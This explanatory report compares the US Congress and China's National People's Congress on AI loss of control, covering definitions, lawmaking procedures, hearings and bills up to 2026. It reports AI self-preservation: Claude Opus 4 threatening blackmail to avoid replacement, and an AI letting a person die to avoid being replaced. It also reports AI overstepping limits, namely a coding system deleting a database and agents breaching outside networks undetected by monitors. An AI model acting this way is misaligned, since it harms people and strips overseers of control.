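# The US Congress and China's National People's Congress on uncontrollable AI

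## What can each legislature do, and what does losing control of AI mean?

The United States Congress and China's National People's Congress (NPC) are the national legislatures of the two countries that build most of the world's leading AI systems. Both have had to deal with the possibility that such a system could escape the control of the people who run it. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted no statute on the safety of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), and the NPC had not passed the comprehensive AI law that China announced in 2023. Much of the activity has come instead from presidents and federal agencies in the United States, and from the Communist Party, the cabinet and the internet regulator in China. Whether each legislature leads or follows its executive depends partly on its powers and partly on how one defines leading.

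### Loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. If a system does something its operator didn't intend, but the operator can switch it off and repair it, the operator is still in control.

Experts have not settled on one definition of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models uses a broader definition, under which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows why the wording matters, using the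 case of a coding system that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The European definition covers that incident, but the international report's does not, because people easily regained control. The definition given above falls between these two, since it excludes the database incident but does not require the loss of control to be catastrophic or permanent.

American legislators have drafted more loosely. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, lists seven kinds of behaviour joined by "or", and the first is behaving contrary to instructions or programming. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that ignores a request to keep its answer short, unless a court applied the closing words, about harm to humanity, to the whole list. Stix and colleagues prefer to grade events by severity and by how hard they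 are to interrupt. Their lowest grade, "deviation", covers events that cause less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a limit they adapted from a US homeland-security threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control means something like human extinction. They found only 12 scenarios in 130 works that were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost, so the scale rests on few cases.

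Misuse is a different problem from loss of control. When a criminal uses a model to write malware, the model does what its user wants, and the remedy is to police users and restrict access. The two problems can overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that someone could deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control. Such a case starts as misuse and becomes loss of control once the people responsible for the system can no longer regain control of it.

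Loss of control is harder to distinguish from ordinary malfunction, because both can have the same cause. Researchers mostly worry about misalignment, in which a system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. But Stix and colleagues argue that a simple fault could also cause a loss of control if the system already had enough access and authority. The two differ in whether people can still intervene. A law against malfunction can therefore look much like any product-safety law, while a law against loss of control has to specify who can intervene, and how, when the operator has failed.

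*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader concept. It criticizes the literature for rarely explaining what control is before discussing its loss, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that view, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and at levels of AI far below superintelligence. The international report separately describes a related idea, "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control wears away. This may be the more common problem, but it calls for different laws, and the narrower definition above excludes it.

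Chinese official texts often call for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that "controllable" (可控, *kekong*) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, with a supply chain that foreigners cannot cut. It does not necessarily refer to runaway machines, though English readers will naturally read it that way. Chinese has a different word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控). China's leader, Xi Jinping, used it in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

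Even then, Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of alignment researchers. An essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a broader idea of human control that includes human judgment and power, which is closer to the passive kind. So the word *kekong* in a Chinese plan or rule is weak evidence that its drafters had loss of control in mind. *Shikong*, or a description of a system people cannot stop, is much stronger evidence.

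### How Congress makes law

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100. Any member can introduce a bill, and doing so doesn't commit anyone else to anything. The bill then goes to one or more committees, which are groups of members that each handle a subject such as commerce or the armed services. The committee's chair largely decides whether the bill goes any further, and most bills stop there. Committees also hold hearings, where members question witnesses on the record. A committee can hold a hearing without a bill, a vote of the chamber or the president's agreement, but a hearing doesn't change the law.

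To advance a bill, the committee amends it and votes to send it to the full chamber. Passage takes a simple majority in each chamber, but senators can keep debate open indefinitely, and closing debate takes 60 votes. Most contested bills therefore need support from both parties. A special budget procedure avoids the 60-vote threshold, but it is meant for taxes and spending, and safety duties for AI companies would hardly fit. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Any bill not enacted by the end of a two-year Congress expires, and the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Since so few bills pass on their own, members often attach unrelated provisions to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

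A bill that completes the legislative process becomes a statute. A statute can impose duties on private companies, set penalties, create an agency and override state laws on the same subject (preemption). An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can start agencies working within a day, but it relies on powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president. It cannot create a crime, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 AI order in January 2025.

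### How the NPC makes law

The full NPC has nearly 3,000 delegates and meets once a year, usually in March, for around ten days. The NPC Standing Committee has about 170 members and normally meets for a few days every two months. It passes the vast majority of national laws, according to the *FAQs* on NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. The full congress keeps for itself the "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions.

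A bill in Congress can start with one member's idea, while a Chinese law usually starts as an item in a legislative plan. The NPC Standing Committee has adopted five-year plans since 1993 and annual ones since 2008, according to NPC Observer's archive. The current five-year plan runs to 2028 and sorts projects by how ready they are. Category I holds 79 bills that the planners intend to submit within the term, Category II holds 51 to submit when conditions allow, and Category III lists areas that need more research. The Communist Party's central leadership must approve each five-year plan, but NPC Observer stresses that the plan is a guideline, and the Standing Committee adjusts it through the annual plans.

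The NPC Standing Committee's annual plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for continued review, 19 for first review and a larger number of preparatory projects. AI appears only among the preparatory projects. Changhao (2025) writes in *March 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, that such projects most likely won't come up for review that year. The State Council, China's cabinet, also publishes an annual plan, and Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported that both plans came out on the same day in May. The cabinet's plan matters because State Council agencies draft many of the bills that the Standing Committee later considers.

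Several bodies can submit a draft law, including the State Council, the supreme court and the NPC's special committees. Ten members of the Standing Committee can also submit one jointly. The Council of Chairpersons, a small group of senior officials who run the Standing Committee, decides what reaches the agenda. A bill then usually gets three readings, each at a separate meeting. At the first, the sponsor explains the draft and members discuss it in groups. Before the second and third, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the text in response to comments and reports on the changes. Two readings are enough if those involved broadly agree, and one is enough if the bill is narrow and uncontested or responds to an emergency. According to NPC Observer, a bill normally takes 6 to 14 months from first reading to passage. It needs a majority of all Standing Committee members to pass,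 and the president cannot veto it.

The Party oversees the whole legislative process, in law as well as in practice. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places legislation under Party leadership. The 2026 plan commits the NPC Standing Committee to report major legislative questions to the Party centre and ask for instructions.

Much of what binds Chinese companies never passes through the NPC at all. The Legislation Law, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains, sets out a hierarchy of legal norms. With technical standards added at the bottom, the ranking runs:

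1. **Law:** the NPC or its Standing Committee passes it.
2. **State Council regulation:** the cabinet issues it.
3. **Departmental rule:** a ministry or agency issues it, for instance the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of AI.
4. **Standard:** a technical specification, either mandatory or recommended.

Departmental rules and mandatory standards rank below laws but still bind the companies they cover. Recommended standards have no legal force, but regulators and companies often use them to judge compliance, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The Legislation Law allows only the legislature to define crimes, set their punishments or create penalties that restrict personal freedom, so no agency could make it a crime to release an uncontrollable model. On some other reserved matters, such as taxation, the legislature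 may authorise the State Council, China's executive, to regulate first, normally for up to five years. The legislature must then pass a law once the regulation has been tested in practice and conditions are ripe.

### Four tests of who is ahead

A legislature could be considered ahead on loss of control if it names the risk before anyone else, orders a study of it, imposes binding duties, or creates a power to stop an AI system. The acts that meet these four tests differ between the two countries.

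| Test | What would count in the United States | What would count in China |
|---|---|---|
| Who names the risk? | A hearing, the text of a bill, a presidential statement | A draft law, a published plan or rule, a leader's speech |
| Who orders it studied? | A statute or executive order that gives an agency the task | An instruction from the Party, the NPC or the State Council |
| Who imposes binding duties? | A statute, or an agency rule that rests on one | A law, a State Council regulation, a departmental rule or a mandatory standard |
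| Who creates a power to stop a system? | A statute, or an order under an existing statute | A law, or a regulation or rule within an agency's powers |

The answers can differ because some acts are much harder than others. A committee chair can name the risk by holding a hearing. Imposing a duty takes both chambers, usually 60 senators, and the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. Congress could therefore discuss loss of control years before the White House does and still be the last to bind companies, or never do so. In China, the executive branch can act more easily. An agency can issue a departmental rule without a vote in the NPC, so binding duties may arrive while the legislature still lists AI among its preparatory projects.

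The third and fourth tests can also give different results. A company may have to report that a model resists shutdown while no official has authority to order the shutdown. Or a regulator may have a broad power to suspend online services that was written for illegal content but would also cover a runaway system. That power would earn some credit under the fourth test, though less than one designed for the purpose, because taking a service offline for the public does not necessarily stop the model from running on its developer's own machines.

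All of this assumes that the legislature and the executive can disagree, which is doubtful in China. If the Party approves the NPC's plans and also directs the cabinet and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NPC may be acting after the CAC only because the Party chose that order. The voting record supports this doubt. The full NPC has never voted down an item on its agenda. Its Standing Committee has rejected one bill outright in its history and shelved four others indefinitely, and NPC Observer thinks it unlikely to depart from the Party leadership's decisions today. In the United States, the president cannot order a senator to vote for a bill, even when one party holds the White House and both chambers.

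The objection changes the question but does not make it irrelevant. Drafts do change between readings. The 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organisations was markedly milder than its earlier versions, which NPC Observer attributes to probable arguments behind the scenes. The choice between a departmental rule and a law also matters, whoever makes it, because a rule can be issued and replaced quickly, while a law ranks above the agency's own rules and can carry a prison sentence. For China, then, "ahead" and "behind" mostly describe which instrument the Party has used so far, rather than rivalry between institutions.

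## What has Congress heard about loss of control in its hearings?

Since 2023, company heads, academic researchers and former employees of AI companies have publicly warned the Senate, and later the House as well, that people could lose control of AI. Some of the warnings came at formal committee hearings, which have an official transcript. Others came at forums, roundtables and briefings, where the only record is what participants choose to publish.

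### The Senate, 2023 and 2024

On 16 May 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could do significant harm to the world in many ways.

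Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident, and asked what rules they would write. Altman proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The safety tests he suggested included checking whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Two years later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

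The Judiciary subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023 to hear from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei spoke mostly about the danger that models would help people make biological weapons within two or three years, and treated autonomous systems as a longer-term risk. Bengio thought human-level AI could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years, and urged governments to fund defences against systems that escape human control. Russell made the most specific proposal for stopping a system, a mandatory kill switch to be used if an AI broke into other computers or replicated itself. His proposal is close to the fourth test above, a power to stop a system, and came three years before AI models broke into real companies' networks. Blumenthal pressed the witnesses on how near superhuman systems were, while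 the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, focused more on Taiwan's chip factories and Google's stake in Anthropic.

On 6 December 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios", one of nine on AI that autumn. Bengio and Russell returned, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic took part. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects uncontrolled AI to be catastrophic, asked for international limits and controls on computing hardware. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, thought such fears were overblown. Participants published written statements, but the public could not hear the senators' questions.

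The Judiciary subcommittee heard from former AI company insiders on 17 September 2024. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told senators that the leading companies were serious about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and that the worst outcome could be human extinction. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AGI could come in as little as three years and said nobody knew how to keep it under control. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, also testified. Toner and Saunders made much the same case as Bengio and Russell but could also describe how seriously the companies took it.

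### The House China committee, June 2025

The House discussed loss of control more fully on 25 June 2025, at a hearing about beating China held by its select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records three witnesses: Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Republican chair, John Moolenaar, opened by talking about chip smuggling and a new Cold War.

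The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then played a clip from *The Matrix*, which he said showed the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army that had broken loose from human control. He called that army a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. He moved from loss of control to misuse when he warned that Chinese AGI would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should come out until people knew it was safe, a remedy that applied to both dangers.

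Beall argued that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage. The other, "humanity against time", was towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the second race, he said, people may lose control of what they build. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure loss-of-control and weaponisation risks. If uncontrollable systems looked imminent, he also wanted a narrow dialogue with China about safeguards that each side could verify.

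Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, instead thought that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower and set the rules for everyone else, so the United States should pursue it with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. His conclusion follows only if the winner can control the superintelligence it builds. If Beall was right to doubt this, winning the race could make things worse.

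In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because the country also had to get safety right. He told the committee about an experiment in which Anthropic had its own model, Claude Opus 4, act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the affair if it was replaced. Clark said that other leading companies' models behaved similarly when tested, that the situation was extreme, and that nobody had yet seen such behavior in real use. Krishnamoorthi raised a second experiment, in which an AI let a person die to avoid being replaced, and Clark confirmed the result after some hedging.

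Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked Clark whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, so Congress would hear about such behaviour in American models but might not in Chinese ones. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. Later events have supported his doubt. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki for two months without any monitoring system catching it, and that two outside researchers found it by searching the internet.

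Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, asked about AI systems that conduct their own research and development, sometimes in ways people cannot control. Clark answered that if a system occasionally resorts to blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor. Beall drew the red line at systems able to build their successors, which is where he saw the danger starting. Moran agreed, though he had asked how the United States could harness this ability while denying it to China.

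Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked the questions least tied to the race with China. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether that could have global consequences however well the United States managed its own. She then asked about loss of control in the strict sense, in which a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers, and nobody answered at the hearing.

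Four of the 14 members who questioned witnesses asked directly about systems escaping or resisting human control: Democrats Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda, and Republicans Dunn and Moran. The other ten asked mainly about chips, energy, jobs, state laws and Chinese espionage, though a few came close. Seth Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI. Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether too much safety would slow the country down. Mahnken said it absolutely could, and that he suspected China was not having a similar conversation about risk.

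Ro Khanna came closest to proposing a requirement for companies. He asked whether some high-risk AI should undergo mandatory third-party checks, since federal testing was voluntary. Clark thought it was too early for that and wanted government and industry to agree on the tests first, ideally within a year. He also expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, which would have left Congress only months to turn those tests into law.

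### A House Oversight hearing, September 2025

Twelve weeks later, on 17 September 2025, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the future of AI that touched briefly on loss of control. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the chair, Republican Nancy Mace, asked what would worry witnesses most once AI could build its own successors. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, answered, "That we lose control in some manner". He meant losing control either of the AI systems themselves or of the spread of powerful capabilities. Mace followed up only on the second, with a question about hacking.

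Eric Burlison, a Republican, read out the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better ones and leave human intelligence behind, but he asked Hammond only for recent successes in self-improvement. In a second round of questions, he asked how anyone could give an AI values when people cannot agree on theirs. Hammond called this an unsolved problem, especially once systems act autonomously. Burlison then moved on to data privacy and nuisance phone calls.

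When Eli Crane asked what responsible regulation would look like, Hammond brought up control again. He wanted the government to monitor frontier models and fund research into controlling and interpreting them, because companies were investing too little in it. Of the other two witnesses, Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry body, wanted a ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution was sceptical of AGI and existential threats for the foreseeable future, and was more concerned about fraud, bias and lost jobs. Most questions were about these two witnesses' concerns or about energy, chips and China.

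Not all the members followed the testimony closely. Hammond told Mace that 2026 was an aggressive date for the "singularity", the point at which AI builds its own successors, and said he expected something like it this decade. Minutes later John McGuire, a Republican, wrongly said Hammond had predicted it for 2026.

### Panels and briefings in 2026

On 16 April 2026 McGuire and other members of a congressional subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced on Representative Min's website, the discussion turned existential as each lawmaker aired anxieties. McGuire worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion. This is a concern about control because the system would be overriding the people in command. In September McGuire had asked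 mostly about China and energy. Others at the roundtable raised sexual deepfakes and federal workers' use of chatbots.

Senator Bernie Sanders held an event at the Capitol on 29 April (30 April in China) that scientists in Beijing joined by video, but it was not a formal hearing. The US speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The speakers from China were Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Sanders, an independent who sits with the minority Democrats, chairs no committee. His office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* describes only scientists whom he "convened" at the Capitol, and Xue's institute called the event a public meeting.

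The warnings were blunter than most testimony. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI well above 20 percent and said companies were trying to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it. Krueger estimated that they could build superintelligence within five years, Responsible Statecraft reported. Zeng thought existing systems posed catastrophic risks because people overestimate what the technology understands.

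Xue, an adviser to the Chinese government, said governments had done so little together because of uncertainty about the risks, the slow pace of governance and rivalry between states. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reproduces the exchange. Speaking inside the Capitol, Xue suggested that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. Ten months earlier, Mahnken had suspected that China was having no such conversation.

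The Judiciary hearings of 2023 and 2024 and the forum on doomsday scenarios contradict Sanders's statement to the audience that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the extinction threat. It would have been more defensible to say that those discussions had produced no law.

After AI agents got out of test environments in the summer of 2026, Sanders arranged another meeting, a private, bipartisan briefing for senators. Maria Curi broke the news in Axios' *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026). According to The Next Web's preview, the briefing was scheduled for 16 September and would last one hour. The planned speakers were Tegmark, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No AI company was due to speak, and the planned topics included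 a pause in development.

The Next Web contrasted this line-up with the 2023 forums, where technology executives told senators which rules they could accept. The contrast is fair for some of the forums, but the December one included several of the industry's sharpest critics. Cotra's inclusion was newer, because she could explain a real breach, while earlier witnesses had described laboratory experiments or forecasts. A private briefing lets senators ask basic questions without cameras but leaves the public no transcript to check.

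### What the hearings have produced

The clearest product of the hearings is a public record, which includes Altman's 2023 support for licensing, Clark's assurance to Dunn, and Clark's timetable for tests. Anyone can now compare those statements with what the companies later did or asked for. But the record has gaps. Nobody answered Tokuda's question about states losing control during the June 2025 hearing, though it was perhaps the most pertinent one asked there.

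It is harder to show that hearings led to bills. The strongest case is the framework for an AI law that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023, after two hearings at which witnesses had called for licensing or mandatory safeguards. The framework centred on a licensing body. Krishnamoorthi, by contrast, announced his AGI Safety Act in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken, so he did not get the idea from the hearing, though it gave him an audience. Sanders also had his proposal first. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, announced the bill on 3 September 2026, 13 days before the planned briefing. Such meetings may still win supporters for a bill.

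### Has members' understanding grown?

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the June 2025 hearing the most AGI-serious discussion in the history of Congress. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members' awareness would have been unthinkable only months before, but acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking and recalled a similar wave of concern in spring 2023.

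Members' questions about loss of control became more precise between 2023 and 2025, and began to address what the AI system itself might do. In May 2023, Blumenthal knew of Altman's warning about superhuman AI but turned the discussion to jobs. Kennedy raised the possibility that AI could kill everyone, but he pictured a reckless group of people using it. By June 2025, Dunn cited a particular experiment and asked whether a model might behave well for six months and then change. Moran understood why AI that designs AI is a special case, and Tokuda described an AI that answers to no state.

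But how much Congress hears about loss of control depends on the hearing. In June 2025, two of the three witnesses raised it in their opening statements, and members could ask about blackmail research from that month. In September, only one witness did so, the agenda was broader, and the subject got a few minutes. Members of the China committee returned to their usual subject in 2026. On the day of the April roundtable, Khanna was pressing witnesses on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a rival's, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). A House cybersecurity hearing that year, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, also opened with distillation and the spread of Chinese models.

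The comparison also relies on a few people. Staff write many of the questions, so a well-informed question may show only that the member has a good adviser. Blumenthal and Hawley had heard most of the argument about control by July 2023, so the comparison starts from a higher level of understanding than the exchange about jobs suggests. By 2026 more members of both parties could describe loss of control, and some did so without prompting from a witness. Most of their colleagues' questions in these hearings were still about China, jobs and chips.

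## What did Congress propose and enact before the incidents of summer 2026?

Between September 2023 and June 2026, members of Congress proposed licences for AI developers, a ban on releasing models the government had not tested, and compulsory reports about models that resist shutdown. None of these became law. Congress did enact a study of catastrophic risks, a statement of policy on nuclear weapons and a planning committee in the Pentagon, all through the annual defence bill. These measures direct the government's own work and place no duty on AI developers.

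### Licences and weapons tests, 2023 and 2024

The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley announced in September 2023 was an outline, not a bill. The copy published by Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

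The framework sets no fines. It relies on enforcement by the new body and on lawsuits by people whom an AI system has harmed. It also doesn't mention loss of control. The full text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), calls for "safety brakes", but these are notice that an AI is making a decision and a right to have a human review it. They would help someone whom an algorithm had refused a loan, but not an operator who could no longer control a system.

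Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The two senators' bill on advanced models came two years later and left the decision on licensing to a future Congress.

*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Reed, presented a second group of senators' proposal for federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. (This Moran is Jerry Moran, a Republican senator from Kansas, not Nathaniel Moran, the Texas congressman who appears below.) The four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, turned the proposal into the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney introduced on 19 December 2024.

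That bill applies to models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, can be used by people in the United States, and are either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology or cyber operations. Owners of very large data centres would also have to report them, with the threshold set at a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A centre with that capacity could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

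A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation. Before releasing a model, the developer would run it through the evaluation and send the office the results. The office could then open a review lasting up to 90 days, and its head could prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough to address the risks. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

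This is a real power to stop a model, but the bill confines it to misuse. The office may require developers to test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would measure those risks against what a person could do without the model, which makes sense for a terrorist using a chatbot but much less for a model acting on its own. A model that lied to its developers and resisted shutdown could pass if it was no use for weapons or hacking. The bill comes closest to addressing loss of control with a study every two years of "unforeseen challenges and new risks".

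The power also applies only to release outside the developer's custody, so a company could go on using a prohibited model internally. The bill never took effect, because it expired with that Congress two weeks after Romney introduced it. The *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, which a Senate committee had sent to the full chamber the day before Romney introduced his bill, expired at the same time.

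### The AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act at the June 2025 hearing. Transformer quoted him as saying that he was still working on the bill, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. He named no enforcing agency or penalty, and the bill does not appear to have been introduced.

The first requirement would be very hard to enforce. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a model shares human values, and a court would first have to decide whose values counted. The second would be easier to apply because judges already know how to recognize fraud or trespass. But human laws punish people, and the announcement did not specify who would be held responsible if an AGI broke one.

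### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill defines loss of control and would require the government to test for it. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy, which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

The bill counts a company as a covered developer once it takes steps to start training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. But it defines a covered system as one that "was trained" above that threshold, so a lawyer might argue that the duties begin only later. The bill also covers anyone who owns or substantially modifies such a model. The Energy Secretary could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it, so the law could easily fall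 behind if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

The company would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the department asked for and needed to run it. The bill lists what this may include:

- the model's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are enough to run a copy
- the interface or other software through which the model operates
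- details of the training and the model's architecture

With the weights and the code, government testers would have far more than a test report. They could run the model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of it, and look for behaviour that it shows only under unusual conditions. The drawback is that one department could end up holding copies of all the most capable American models, which would make it an obvious target for foreign spies.

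The department would then run classified tests, including attempts by expert attackers to bypass the model's safeguards, and give the company a formal report. It would also recommend ways to contain the model if something went wrong.

If the company refused to take part or withheld material, it would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The 2024 bill used the same figure as a maximum. The company also could not release the model, whether by selling access or publishing the weights, but the only stated penalty for breaking that ban is the same daily fine. A year of violations would cost at least $365 million, which the richest developers might be able to pay. The bill lacks the Romney bill's prison term and its express power to seek a court order.

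As written, the bill makes release depend on a company's participation in testing and not on the result, so a company that cooperates faces no consequence if its model does badly. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) obscured this by describing fines for each day that a tool operated "without government clearance", but the bill contains no clearance step. It doesn't define "participate" either, so the department might be able to delay a release by insisting that the tests were unfinished, though that would be a weak basis for stopping a dangerous model.

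Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) reads the bill more accurately. It notes that the Energy Department would get no power to regulate developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to regulation in practice and would certainly lead to formal regulatory powers. "Certainly" is too strong, since only Congress could grant those powers. But the sponsors do seem to want something like this, because much of the bill is about planning what comes next.

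#### What counts as a loss-of-control scenario

A loss-of-control scenario, under the bill, is one in which an AI system does any of seven things. It may:

1. behave contrary to its instructions or programming
2. deviate from rules that its designers or operators have set
3. alter operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
4. operate beyond its intended scope
5. pursue goals other than the intended ones
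6. subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms
7. otherwise behave unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

Only the sixth clearly describes a system that people may be unable to stop. "Scheming behavior" is defined separately as deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding capabilities or objectives. The broader category of "adverse AI incident" covers both, along with weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets.

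The breadth of this definition of loss of control matters less here than it would in a criminal statute, where it would be a serious flaw, because the definition decides only what the department tests for and collects data on. A developer whose model met the definition would owe no fine and would have to report the event only if the department asked.

#### The permanent regime

The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and a structure for oversight, possibly including a new agency. It would outline automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. It would assess whether the tested systems might escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence, and set out what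 the government could do if the tests showed such a danger was imminent.

The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. One option listed in the bill is "potential nationalization", an unusual phrase in a Republican senator's bill about private companies.

The department has up to 90 days to set up the programme, which could leave only about nine months for testing before the first plan is due. Chemical Facility Security News points out that the bill provides no new money. The Romney bill had authorised $50 million. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

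This design would let Congress learn what the models can do before deciding how to regulate them, but the government would have no authority to act on an alarming result while Congress considered the plan. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, still listed the bill as introduced in August 2026. The bill's sponsors pressed for a vote the next month, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

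### Research, a moratorium and incident reports

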